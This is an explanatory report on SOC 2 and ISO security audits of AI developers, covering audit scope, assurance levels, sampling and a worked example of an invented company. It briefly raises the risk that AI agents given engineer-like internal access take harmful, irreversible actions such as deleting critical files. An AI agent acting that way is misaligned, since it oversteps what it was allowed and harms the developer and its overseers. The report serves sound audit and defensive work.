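# Third-Party Security Audits and Certifications of AI Developers: SOC 2, ISO Standards and Their Limits

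## What a security audit of an AI developer can be asked to show

In a third-party security audit, someone from outside a company checks how it protects its data and systems, then reports a conclusion for other people to use. AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hire outside firms to do this and show the results to customers, regulators and sometimes the public. Most of the methods are older than the AI industry. Accountants designed the best-known one, the SOC 2 examination, for businesses such as payroll processors and cloud providers. Like those businesses, an AI developer holds other people's data and sells a service over the internet. But it also has assets that no payroll processor has, and an audit that satisfies a customer's purchasing department may not cover them.

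### What an AI developer has to protect, and from whom

The familiar part is customer data, meaning the prompts people type, the files they upload and the answers they get back. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes deeper outside audits of the leading AI companies. It puts theft of customer data in the same risk category as theft of a model, theft of research and sabotage of highly capable AI systems.

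Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The US research organization RAND (2024) built its study of AI security around them because they condense the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into training. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the model's structure before training. RAND put the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. With these, the thief can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It pointed to a Meta model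 in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Weights are large, running to terabytes for the biggest models, so bulk copying is easier to notice or block than the theft of research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, examines the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. An idea of this kind can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, or leave with an engineer who remembers it. The study lists 44 routes by which such ideas might leak, and the experts consulted for it thought that routes through people were highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

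An audit can also be asked to show integrity, meaning that the training data, code and deployed system are protected against tampering. Tampering can change what the model does for everyone who uses it, even if nothing is stolen. RAND's 2024 study acknowledged this danger but left it out of scope, so meeting its recommendations on theft is not evidence of protection against sabotage.

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 study, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals after money to well-funded state operations. It identifies 38 distinct ways of getting at the weights. Insiders are also a risk, even when they mean no harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat careless talk at conferences and social events as a major risk that technical measures alone cannot fix. Attackers can also get in through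 suppliers, such as a cloud company that hosts the machines holding the weights, or a stranger who maintains a software library the training code depends on.

The newest threat is the developer's own AI. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on its own, and a developer may give it much the same access to internal systems as an engineer has. Brundage and colleagues note that developers run internal tools with broader permissions than their public products, and they want auditors to consider the risk that AI systems take harmful, irreversible actions, such as deleting critical files. Many ordinary security measures assume a human employee, and some, such as background checks and the threat of dismissal, have no obvious equivalent for an agent.

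### The three parties, and why outsiders cannot see everything

Any audit involves a company that makes a claim, an auditor who tests it and an outsider who relies on the result. Accountants call them the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended user. *The five elements*, guidance from ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, says an engagement meets the international framework only if it has at least one intended user other than the responsible party. If a company hires a consultant to find its weak spots and keeps the findings to itself, the work is therefore advice rather than an audit.

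According to ICAEW, when a business wants assurance about an outsourced service provider, the auditor's client is normally the business that will use the report. With SOC 2, the provider usually hires the accountant and gives copies of the report to its customers. This is practical because one examination can serve thousands of customers, but it also means that the provider chooses and pays its own examiner.

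Much of the evidence about a developer's security would help an attacker if it were published. A diagram of the network where the weights sit, or a list of servers awaiting repair, would be more useful to a thief than to a customer. Some of the evidence belongs to other people, or falls under privacy law, trade-secret protection or export controls that limit which foreign nationals may see it. Brundage and colleagues add that the material needs expert judgment to interpret. Few customers could do much with a year of access logs. But Brundage and colleagues also think outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves. An auditor offers a compromise by examining the confidential material and reporting a conclusion. Outsiders then have to trust the auditor, and they need to know how competent the auditor was and how much the company let the auditor see.

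### Five kinds of outside checking

"Audit" can refer to several services, which the table sorts by their inputs and outputs. In this report, a control is a specific measure that a company says it takes, such as removing an employee's access within one day of their departure.

| Kind of check | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The company's written statement about its controls, plus evidence that an independent accountant gathers | A signed opinion on whether the statement is fair |
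| Certification | The company's management system (its policies, roles and internal reviews) and a published standard | A certificate from an accredited body |
| Government authorization | A file of security evidence about a particular service, set against official requirements | Permission for government agencies to use the service |
| Penetration testing | Skilled testers, permission to attack and agreed limits | A list of weaknesses and of the attack paths that worked |
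| Expert assessment with inside access | Specialists with access to non-public systems, documents and staff | A reasoned judgment, public in whole or in part |

Attestation, certification and authorization all compare a company with requirements written in advance, such as those the US FedRAMP program sets for cloud services that federal agencies want to use. Penetration testers have more freedom. Brundage and colleagues describe them as looking for failures that nobody anticipated and chaining small weaknesses together until they reach a goal, such as stealing sensitive data. A successful break-in proves that the defenses would fail against an attacker of similar skill and effort, but a failed attempt proves much less, since a real state might succeed where testers imitating one did not.

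Expert assessment with inside access is the newest of the five and has no settled form. In an early example, the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that a basic engagement of this type costs $300,000 to $600,000 and takes a few weeks to a few months. They concede that it would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. Confidential contracts usually determine what the assessors may see and publish, so two assessments with similar titles can be based on very different evidence.

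### Where SOC reports came from

SOC 2 is an attestation created in response to customers' requests for a report that accountants did not have. Before 2011, US accountants examined outside service providers under a standard called SAS 70, which was meant to support audits of financial statements. If a company outsourced its payroll, for example, its auditor needed to know whether the payroll firm's controls were sound. Customers began to request SAS 70 reports about security and privacy, which the standard did not cover. *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), a Journal of Accountancy article by Chris Halterman, who chaired a task force on the subject at the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), describes the three types of report that replaced it. SOC 1 took over the financial-reporting work, under a standard that applies to reports from June 15, 2011, according to *Understanding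 the New SOC Reports* from ISACA, the association of IT auditors. SOC 2 covered security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. SOC 3 was a shorter version that a company could post on its website.

Halterman's explanation of the demand for audits still holds. A company that outsources a task remains answerable for it to its own customers and regulators. His example was a health care provider that hires a contractor to analyze patient outcomes. The provider has made privacy promises to its patients but has little means of checking that the contractor keeps them. It could ask for a list of security measures, but without common criteria each contractor describes its measures differently, and no independent person has checked the description. A law firm that sends client documents to an AI model is in the same position. By 2026, some companies were seeking audits out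 of habit or contractual obligation rather than for these reasons. Many seek a SOC 2 report because a business partner's contract requires one, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*.

This origin shaped what the report covers. *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* shows that a SOC 2 examination generally concerns the system that provides a service to customers. SOC for Cybersecurity, a separate and more recent product, generally concerns the whole organization's security program. The difference matters a great deal for an AI developer, because Brundage and colleagues warn of companies with a well-defended public product and comparatively exposed training infrastructure. An examination of the product alone could be entirely accurate and still miss the systems where the weights are stored.

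### How sure the auditor is

The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2022), a US body concerned with public company auditing, describes the goal of an examination as reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level that auditors also seek for financial statements. A SOC 2 examination aims for this level. Accountants give a lower level, called limited assurance, in a lighter engagement called a review.

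IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results, defines reasonable and limited assurance by their engagement risk. This is the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the company's information is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an "acceptably low level in the circumstances" and gives an opinion, for instance that the controls worked. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and says only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. Neither definition sets a percentage, so the acceptable level of risk is a matter of professional judgment.

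An examination accordingly takes more work than a review. Under PCAOB's *AT Section 9101*, guidance from the US audit regulator on examinations of defense contractors, an examiner has to do more than read policies and question staff. A review relies on questions and analysis of figures, though the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026) stresses that questions alone are insufficient even for a review. So "nothing came to our attention" means little unless the reader knows how much checking the auditor did.

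Even reasonable assurance is much better at catching mistakes than lies. The international standard's definition of a misstatement includes intentional ones and omissions, but the auditor starts from what the company provides. In a SOC 2 examination, management chooses which services to include, writes the description of the system and signs a statement that its information is complete. If a developer forgets to close some former employees' accounts, an auditor who compares a sample of leavers with the access records has a fair chance of noticing. But if a manager deliberately leaves an entire cluster of computers off the inventory, an auditor who samples from that inventory may find that every item passes.

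Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, and note that even financial auditing, with its long history, has a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the limits explicit. At the first two levels, auditors can find errors but are unlikely to uncover intentional deception. The third should catch most concealment. The fourth, which adds tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, should hold up against a company that cheats at every opportunity. They place reasonable assurance at the second level, and in January 2026 they judged the third very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. In February 2026 the AICPA proposed that examiners do more to assess the risk of fraud, which would narrow the gap somewhat. For now, a clean SOC 2 opinion offers limited reassurance to a customer who suspects a developer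 of lying.

### Existing, operating, and stopping an attacker

An AI developer might have a rule that people who leave the company lose access within one day. In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the auditor assesses whether, on a single date, the company had adopted the rule and set up its systems to carry it out, and whether this control was suitably designed. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the control operated over a period of months, which the auditor tests by checking what happened to people who left during that time.

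It is harder for an audit to show whether a control would stop a given attacker. A rule that removes departing employees' access does not stop a criminal who buys a current engineer's password, however faithfully the company follows it. A SOC 2 opinion addresses whether controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met its own service commitments and system requirements, judged by the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. It covers resistance to attackers of a particular strength only if the company committed to that. RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* starts instead with the attackers, sorting them by skill and resources. It then sets out the protection a developer would need against each group, in five security levels for model weights.

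## Setting the scope of the audit

The scope of an audit is the set of products, machines, people, suppliers and dates to which the auditor's conclusion applies. The company under audit usually chooses it. In a SOC 2 examination, management sets the scope in the system description, which is the company's own account of the system, and the auditor's opinion covers only that scope.

The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser regards providers' control over audit scope as an old weakness that SOC 2 only partly fixed. Under SAS 70, he writes in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, a provider could choose which controls the auditor looked at. SOC 2 still lets the provider draw the boundary, so companies have an incentive to leave out their weakest processes. Zeltser gives no figures on how often they do, and a company can have innocent reasons for a narrow scope. Whatever the reason,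 buyers can follow his advice to ask which systems and processes the company excluded and compare the boundary with what they rely on.

### Products

The simplest scope is one product that customers pay for. The company has fewer controls to document, gets the report sooner, and doesn't risk a delay from an unfinished product. The argument for a wider scope is that customers rarely stay with one product. A law firm that buys access to an API, which lets its own software send requests to a model, may add a coding assistant a year later and assume the same report covers it. OpenAI's SOC 2 report for early 2025 named four products. By July 2026, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) listed eight business products, at least six of them within its SOC 2 scope.

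Even a long list of audited products can leave out tools offered inside those products. Google includes Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, in its SOC reports and ISO certificates. But Google Cloud's *Compliance certifications and security controls* excludes Antigravity, a tool for AI agents that write software, when customers switch it on inside Gemini Enterprise.

Data can also end up somewhere the customer never considered. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a researcher found that Grok Build, a coding assistant, was sending users' entire code repositories to storage controlled by its maker. Some of those repositories may have contained passwords and access keys. The company said it would delete the data. (It was formerly xAI and then SpaceXAI; *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*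 (Chu, 2026) reports its latest name, SpaceXSI.) A useful scope statement lists both the tool and the storage behind it. The company's public security pages do not mention Grok Build, so a customer cannot tell from them whether an auditor ever looked at either.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for auditing a developer's most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical. Besides its flagship product, a developer may run preview versions for partners, models adapted for particular customers, and copies of weights in a customer's data center. An accurate, favorable finding about the flagship can mislead readers who apply it to these other systems.

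### Infrastructure

Any report on a product has to cover the servers that run it. Deciding which of the developer's other systems to include is harder. A research cluster, the large group of linked computers on which a developer trains models and runs experiments, changes constantly, and researchers may resent having to get a colleague's approval for each change. Customer data may also never reach the cluster. If the audit is meant to reassure customers about their own data, leaving the cluster out can be reasonable.

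Limiting the audit to the public product is a poor choice if readers also want to know whether someone could steal the model. Brundage and colleagues call this error "boundary mismatch". A company may protect its public API well, with secure logins, rate limits and monitoring for abuse, while its training infrastructure, weight storage, experiment records or internal code repositories are less well protected. An attacker will target the weaker systems. Once the weights are stolen, the API's protections no longer matter, and someone who can tamper with training does not need to attack the API.

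Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had AI research stolen, and they think it likely that other cases remain unknown. These thefts show that attackers do target a developer's internal work, but they don't show that either company had a clean audit report on its public product at the time.

A reader can often spot the mismatch in the report. It may describe customer logins at length but never explain how a trained model gets from the research cluster to the servers that handle customer requests. It is also a warning sign if a developer cannot account for all its computing hardware. Brundage and colleagues note that such a gap may mean the company does not fully understand its own activities or is trying to mislead the auditor.

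To fix this, they propose making the whole company the main unit of analysis, including its models and systems, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, though they concede that this is hard to achieve. They would still allow narrower audits if the auditors state what must be true for the examined part to represent the rest. That seems a sensible compromise, since a hospital worried about patient notes does not need an audit of every experimental model.

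### Offices and staff

A scope can also be limited to certain places and kinds of work. EY CertifyPoint (2026) issued Google a quality management certificate that covers only software development, deployment and customer support for enterprise customers, in listed product areas and locations. A security certificate can also be limited in these ways.

Leaving out a sales office with no access to sensitive systems saves work and loses little. It is better to set the scope by what each person's account can access than by building, since a researcher working from home may be able to open the weight store when a receptionist at headquarters cannot. The same applies to AI agents with their own accounts. The scope is too narrow if the auditor checks the accounts of departed support staff and engineers who ran the product, but not those of departed researchers who had access to the weights.

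### Suppliers

AI developers may rent computers from a cloud company, hire contractors to label training data and use software that outsiders maintain. Developers often cannot inspect these suppliers themselves, and many suppliers have their own audit reports, so developers commonly leave suppliers' controls out of the developer's audit. This is fine if the supplier never handles anything valuable.

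Some suppliers hold a developer's most valuable assets. *xAI riemërtohet në SpaceXAI me një logo të re*, an Albanian-language news report from Mesazhi, says that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power in its Colossus data centers, and that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month. SpaceX also owns the maker of Grok, a competitor to both. The report does not specify what Anthropic runs there, but a computer that trains or runs a model must hold its weights while doing so. An audit of how well Anthropic protects its weights would therefore need to establish who can enter those buildings and manage the machines.

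Public supplier lists are a poor guide to who supplies a developer's research and training systems. Mistral's *Who are your subprocessors, and how can I stay updated on changes?* points to a list of companies that process data on behalf of its customers. A supplier that works only on research need not appear on such a list, so buyers who treat it as complete could miss the owner of the training cluster.

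### Period

A Type 2 report covers a period that the company also chooses. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* shows one report for January to June 2025 and another for July 2025 to June 2026. The second period is twice as long as the first and begins immediately after it.

A short period suits a company that needs its first report quickly or has just repaired a control. But a six-month period may include only one or two quarterly checks and no annual one. Zeltser also warns that companies can time the period to avoid a stretch they know was bad, and that controls may weaken once the report is out. Readers should look for gaps between consecutive reports and for a period that starts just after a known incident.

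However well the audit period is chosen, the report gives no evidence about how controls worked after it ends. OpenAI's latest period closed on June 30, 2026. Brundage and colleagues point out that a change of settings, such as giving a model a new tool or relaxing a filter, can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. They want major releases and serious incidents to trigger new reviews. Product lists also change quickly. Google Cloud issued six versions of its list of audited services in 2025.

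### What leading developers say their audits cover

Developers publish some of these choices, in varying detail. Most mention ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. ISO 27017 and 27018 add guidance for cloud services, ISO 27701 covers privacy, and ISO 42001 covers AI management.

Anthropic limits its list to commercial products "such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API" and sends users of its consumer plans to another page. Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, can fall into either group, and it counts as a consumer product when someone uses it through a consumer account.

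OpenAI gives the most detail, but its pages do not quite match. Its *Security & privacy* page lists the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu as covered by the ISO 27001 certificate. The product list of July 2026 adds at least Codex and the versions of ChatGPT for healthcare and teachers. One page may be out of date, so a buyer of Codex should check the certificate itself. According to the Trust Portal, the SOC 2 report covers "our products", but the product list does not include consumer ChatGPT. OpenAI also writes that a registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has evaluated its services, but the badge on the same page reads "Self-Assessment".

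Google Cloud sets the scope of its audits service by service. Its July 2026 list of covered services includes the Gemini app, Gemini in the Workspace office software, and Generative AI on Vertex AI, a service for developers. The list does not include Google AI Studio, another way for developers to use Gemini models. Google separately reports an ISO 42001 certificate and a high-level FedRAMP authorization for Gemini in Workspace.

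Meta's case shows why it matters which of a company's services an audit covers. On one page, Meta advertises SOC 2 and ISO 27001 for a virtual-reality headset management service that it stopped selling in February 2026. Meta's *Llama API Data Commitments* describes a security program for one of its AI services but names no SOC 2 report or ISO certificate. Neither page covers the newer Meta Model API, which is in public preview.

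Other developers say less about what their audits covered. xAI's *Security* states "We are SOC 2 Type 2 compliant" and refers customers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement to its trust center. SpaceXSI's *Trust & Security* promises backups and software updates for "in-scope systems" without naming them. The Grok entry in Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* is a questionnaire that the company filled in itself. Mistral says it complies with SOC 2 and two ISO standards, but does not say for which products. A SOC 2 report covers a particular system, so a claim of compliance means little unless the reader knows which system was audited.

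Among Chinese developers, Alibaba's Qwen Cloud offers both a general SOC 2 report and one for its generative AI platform. Moonshot's *Data Processing and Security* for Kimi mentions "relevant security and compliance certifications" but does not identify them.

| Developer | What it says it holds | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 | Commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API |
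| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2; ISO 27001, 27017, 27018, 27701 and 42001 | SOC 2: the API and business products. ISO 27001: varies between its pages. ISO 42001: consumer and business products "and models" |
| Google Cloud | SOC 1, 2 and 3; ISO 27001, 27017 and 27018 | Named services, including the Gemini app and Gemini Enterprise |
| Meta | SOC 2, SOC 3, ISO 27001, ISO 27018 | Management of virtual-reality headsets |
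| xAI (now SpaceXSI) | SOC 2 Type 2 | Not stated |
| Mistral | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 27701 | Not stated |
| Qwen Cloud (Alibaba) | SOC 1, 2 and 3; ISO 27001; a separate SOC 2 report on generative AI | "GenAI Platform Services" for the separate report; otherwise not stated |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | Unnamed certifications | The API platform |

Readers cannot tell from any of these pages whether an auditor examined a research cluster or the systems that store model weights. OpenAI's ISO 42001 entry comes closest because it mentions models, but that standard concerns how a company manages AI, and the entry does not mention where the weights are stored. The full reports may contain more detail, but until a buyer has read one, the safe assumption is that the audit covers only the named products.

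### An invented developer

Larkfield AI, an invented company, sells access to its models through a customer API. It trains them on a research cluster and keeps finished and unfinished versions in a weight store. Its office systems include laptops, a shared login service and a code repository. Workers at a data-labelling contractor rate sample answers and upload their ratings through accounts on the research cluster. Larkfield commissions a SOC 2 report on "the commercial API".

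| Part of Larkfield | Report on "the commercial API" | Scope redrawn to reach the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Customer API | Covered, including the servers that hold copies of released models | Covered |
| Research cluster | Not covered | Covered, including its accounts and its connections to the internet |
| Weight store | Not covered | Covered, including unreleased models, backups and every transfer out |
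| Office systems | Partly covered: laptops and accounts of the engineers who run the API | Login service, code repository, and the laptops of everyone who can reach the weights; payroll and marketing stay out |
| Data-labelling contractor | Not covered | Its workers' accounts and what those accounts can open |

Suppose a criminal steals a contractor's password and logs in to the research cluster. Someone at Larkfield once gave the contractor's accounts permission to read the weight store and then forgot about it. The criminal copies an unreleased model and sends it out through the cluster's own internet connection. Every control on the API worked and the auditor's opinion was correct, but that opinion didn't cover anything the criminal used.

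To redraw the scope, Larkfield should start by listing every place that holds a copy of the weights, including backups and the machines that test new models. It should then list every account that can read or change a copy, whether the account belongs to a researcher, a contractor, an automated job or an AI agent. The login service is in scope because it grants that access, and the code repository is in scope because its code runs on machines that hold the weights. Payroll can stay out as long as nobody can use it to reach any of these systems.

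Besides moving the boundary, Larkfield needs to add a commitment or requirement about the weights, because a SOC 2 auditor judges controls against the company's own commitments and requirements. So far, Larkfield has promised only to keep customers' data confidential and the API running. It could add, for example, that only named accounts can read the weights and that two people must approve any transfer out of the store. The auditor can then compare the record of transfers with the record of approvals.

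The wider examination will cost more, and its first report may well record failures that Larkfield would rather not show to thousands of customers. Larkfield could instead commission two reports, one on the API for customers and one on the weights for its board, its insurer or a government. Splitting the work creates a risk that neither report covers some part of the system. For example, when Larkfield releases a model, an automated process copies the weights from the store to the API servers, and at least one of the reports has to cover that process.

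## How a SOC 2 examination is carried out

A SOC 2 examination begins with documents that a company writes about itself and ends with the auditor's opinion on them. Larkfield AI, whose scope now also includes the research cluster and weight store, is the example at each step.

### The description and the assertion

Larkfield's managers first write the system description. They follow the AICPA's description criteria, which cover the services, the main promises to customers, the technology and people behind them, and significant changes during the period. Managers also have to disclose serious incidents in which the system's controls failed. They would not have to disclose a theft from a cluster outside the system under that rule, which is another reason for the wider scope.

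The promises matter most, because the auditor will judge the controls by them. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) defines a commitment as a declaration to customers about how a system performs, usually made in a contract, a service level agreement or a public statement. System requirements describe how the system must function for the company to keep its commitments. If Larkfield had promised only "industry-standard security", rather than named accounts and two-person approval for its weights, the auditor would have had much less to test. The accounting firm EY's briefing *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) notes that the AICPA wants companies to describe their main commitments in enough detail for a reader to understand the scope and the controls. Referring readers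 to a description published elsewhere is often not enough.

Management also decides how the examination treats suppliers. *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* gives two options. The inclusive method includes the supplier's relevant controls in the examination, and the carve-out method excludes them. If Larkfield carves out the company that runs its data center, the auditor examines how Larkfield monitors that company but does not test the company's own controls, such as the locks on the building.

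Finally, management signs an assertion. For a Type 2 report, management asserts that the description of the system is accurate, that the controls were suitably designed to meet the company's commitments, and that they operated effectively throughout the period. The auditor's opinion covers the same three points.

### Choosing the categories

The Trust Services Criteria fall into five categories, and a company can commission a report on one or more of them. The auditor usually has to address every criterion in each category the company picks, but the AICPA allows an exception when a criterion does not apply to the service. For example, a company that never collects personal information directly from people can leave out the privacy criterion on collecting it.

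The security category covers unauthorized access, disclosure and damage, including theft of information, so Larkfield could protect its weights under security alone. But the confidentiality category also fits them well, because it applies to any information a company has to restrict to certain people, including trade secrets and other intellectual property, whereas the privacy category applies only to personal information. Larkfield chooses both security and confidentiality, and designates its weights as confidential in the system description.

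Availability is about whether customers can use the service. The AICPA sets no minimum level of performance, so a developer that promises 95% uptime and one that promises 99.9% can both meet the criteria.

Processing integrity, which concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized, is the hardest category to apply to a language model. Baker Tilly, an accounting firm that carries out these examinations, interprets it for AI as having models that consistently deliver reliable outputs, with controls over inputs, processing and results. But few developers would promise that their model's answers are always correct. A more realistic commitment is to send each request to the model version the customer chose and return the answer to the right customer. An auditor can test that, but finding no errors would not mean that the answers were true.

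### The common criteria

All five categories share 33 common criteria, grouped into nine numbered series. A report on security alone uses only these criteria. The other four categories each add their own.

| Series | Subject | An example at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Control environment: integrity, oversight and responsibilities | One executive answers to the board for the security of the weights |
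| CC2 | Communication and information | Larkfield keeps an accurate list of every place that holds a copy |
| CC3 | Risk assessment | Managers consider who might steal a model and how |
| CC4 | Monitoring of controls | An internal team checks that the other controls still work |
| CC5 | Choosing controls and putting them into policy | A written policy requires two approvals for each transfer |
| CC6 | Logical and physical access | Departing staff lose their accounts and badges |
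| CC7 | System operations, including detecting and handling incidents | Staff investigate an unusually large download |
| CC8 | Change management | A second engineer reviews new code before release |
| CC9 | Risk mitigation, including disruption and suppliers | Larkfield checks the data-labelling contractor's security |

The first five series correspond to the 17 principles in the internal control framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), and would suit almost any business. The last four deal more directly with computer systems and contain most of what a security engineer would recognize as security.

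Larkfield then maps its controls to the criteria, usually in a large table. A criterion may need several controls. One control can also support several criteria, as when two-person approval of transfers helps to restrict access and puts a policy into practice. If a criterion has no control, Larkfield must either add one or explain why the criterion does not apply.

### Points of focus and their 2022 revision

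The criteria are broad, so the AICPA supplies points of focus for each one. These are characteristics that managers and auditors may consider when deciding whether the controls satisfy the criterion. The AICPA revised many of the points of focus in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged.

Several of the revisions are useful for an AI developer. According to EY, the points on logical access now encourage companies to consider all relevant infrastructure and every type of account, including those of contractors, vendors and automated services. An AI agent's account seems to belong on that list too. If Larkfield's auditor had considered this point with the research cluster in scope, the contractor's forgotten permission to read the weight store would have been an obvious thing to check. Other new points cover inventories of assets and their locations, software patches, the return of laptops, and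 threats to data recovery after a ransomware attack.

The AICPA's text does not require anyone to assess whether a company has addressed each point of focus, and it lets management adapt points or substitute other characteristics. Some firms nevertheless describe the points as if they were compulsory. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, for example, refers to "new control requirements". Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* is more accurate in saying that the company and the auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criteria.

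A company does not have to address every point of focus, because some may not apply to it. A ten-person company with no offices, for example, does not need the physical security of a data center operator. The AICPA also considers the list of points probably incomplete for most companies, so a developer could address all of them and still have an important gap. Because the points are optional, a reader of a SOC 2 report cannot assume that the auditor considered any particular one.

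### Assessing risk and choosing tests

Before testing, the auditor considers where the description might be wrong and which controls are most likely to fail. The AICPA's list of things that create risk for a company includes new technologies, changes in key managers, greater processing volume and outsiders with access to the system. Suppose Larkfield doubled its research cluster in March and lost its head of infrastructure in April. A careful auditor would test the cluster's accounts more heavily and sample plenty of dates after April.

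Auditors have four main ways to test a control. Take Larkfield's rule that people who leave lose access within one day:

- **Inquiry.** The auditor asks the IT manager what happens when someone leaves. This is quick, but it mostly shows what the manager believes.
- **Observation.** The auditor watches a technician close an account. People tend to follow procedures when an auditor is watching, so this proves little about other days.
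- **Inspection.** The auditor reads the record that shows when each account closed. A record made automatically at the time is better evidence than a spreadsheet that someone filled in before the audit.
- **Re-performance.** Each month Larkfield compares its payroll with its open accounts. The auditor repeats one month's comparison independently and checks that the results match.

Auditors combine these methods. They may test an automated control only once or twice because they expect software to do the same thing every time unless someone changes it. This is reliable only if the company's change management is sound, so a weak result under CC8 can undermine the evidence for many other controls.

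### Three controls from criterion to test

**Departing staff.** Criterion CC6.2 calls for a company to authorize users before giving them access and to remove their credentials when they should no longer have access. Larkfield's control is its one-day rule for closing accounts. The auditor obtains a list of the 120 people who left during the period, picks 25, and compares each departure time with the time the login service closed the account. The list has to include everyone who left, but payroll omits contractors, so the auditor also needs a list from the labelling company.

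The test can also miss access keys that work without the login service. If a researcher has created such a key, closing their main account does not necessarily cancel it, but a test that checks only the login service would still record a success. The auditor therefore needs to ask what else each person could use to get in.

**Changes to the system.** Criterion CC8.1 covers how a company authorizes, tests, approves and implements changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. At Larkfield, a second engineer must approve all code before it goes live. The auditor inspects the repository's settings, watches someone try to release code without approval, and checks whether 25 real changes were each approved by someone other than the author. Wolf & Company stresses this separation because people who approve their own work can easily let a mistake through or hide a malicious change.

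But many changes to an AI product are made outside ordinary code, such as when Larkfield releases a new version of the model, edits its standing instructions, or lets it use a new tool. If the control covers only the code repository, all of these changes could reach customers without a second person's approval. AI agents that write code complicate the test further. When an engineer approves code that an agent wrote on the engineer's own instructions, the records may show two names although only one person was involved.

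Criterion CC6.7 concerns restricting and protecting information as it moves, including model weights. Larkfield requires two approvals for each transfer out of the weight store. To test this, the auditor should sample transfers from the storage system's own log and look for the matching approvals. A sample drawn from the approval forms would miss any transfer that nobody approved.

### What a sample of 25 can show

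The AICPA's criteria do not specify sample sizes, so auditors use their judgment. They often test around 25 instances of a control that operates frequently and perhaps two of a control that operates quarterly.

If Larkfield fails to close 5% of leavers' accounts on time, each randomly chosen leaver has a 95% chance of showing no failure. An auditor who does everything correctly would still miss the problem about 28% of the time, because the chance that all 25 sampled leavers show no failure is 0.95^25.

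If the auditor finds no failures in a sample of 25, the control's true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 11%. This is the usual 95% upper bound, the failure rate at which a sample of 25 would contain no failures only 5% of the time. It comes from solving (1 − p)^25 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25).

| Sample size, with no failures found | Chance of missing a 5% failure rate | Chance of missing a 1% failure rate | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
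|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 28% | 78% | 11% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% | 7% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% | 5% |
| 299 | Almost zero | 5% | 1% |

These figures depend on some assumptions:

- The auditor picks items at random from a complete list.
- Each item has the same chance of failure, independently of the others.
- The auditor recognizes a failure on seeing one.
- The list is long compared with the sample.

The last assumption matters least. Larkfield has 120 leavers, and if exactly six of them kept their access, a sample of 25 would miss all six about 24% of the time. The other assumptions can be badly wrong, since accounts may stay open mainly for contractors or during two weeks when the IT manager was on vacation.

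Even a very reliable control can leave an attacker an opening. If the control fails for 1% of leavers, an auditor who samples 25 of them has a 78% chance of finding no failures. Yet with 120 leavers, there is also about a 70% chance that at least one account stayed open, and an attacker needs only one. In a financial audit, a few small errors in thousands of invoices may not matter because their total is small. Access failures don't average out this way, because the harm depends on whose account stayed open. A former researcher's account could give direct access to the model weights, even if a former receptionist's may be harmless.

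Larkfield's auditor can do better by checking all of the most sensitive accounts instead of a sample. If only 15 of the 120 leavers could read the weights, checking all 15 would take less work than checking 25 leavers at random. If the lists of leavers and open accounts are both digital, the auditor could compare them in full. This would remove the sampling problem, but either list could still be incomplete.

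### Exceptions and the opinion

The auditor finds one engineer in the sample of 25 whose account stayed open for nine days, and records this as an exception beside the description of the test. With one failure in 25, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 11% to almost 18%.

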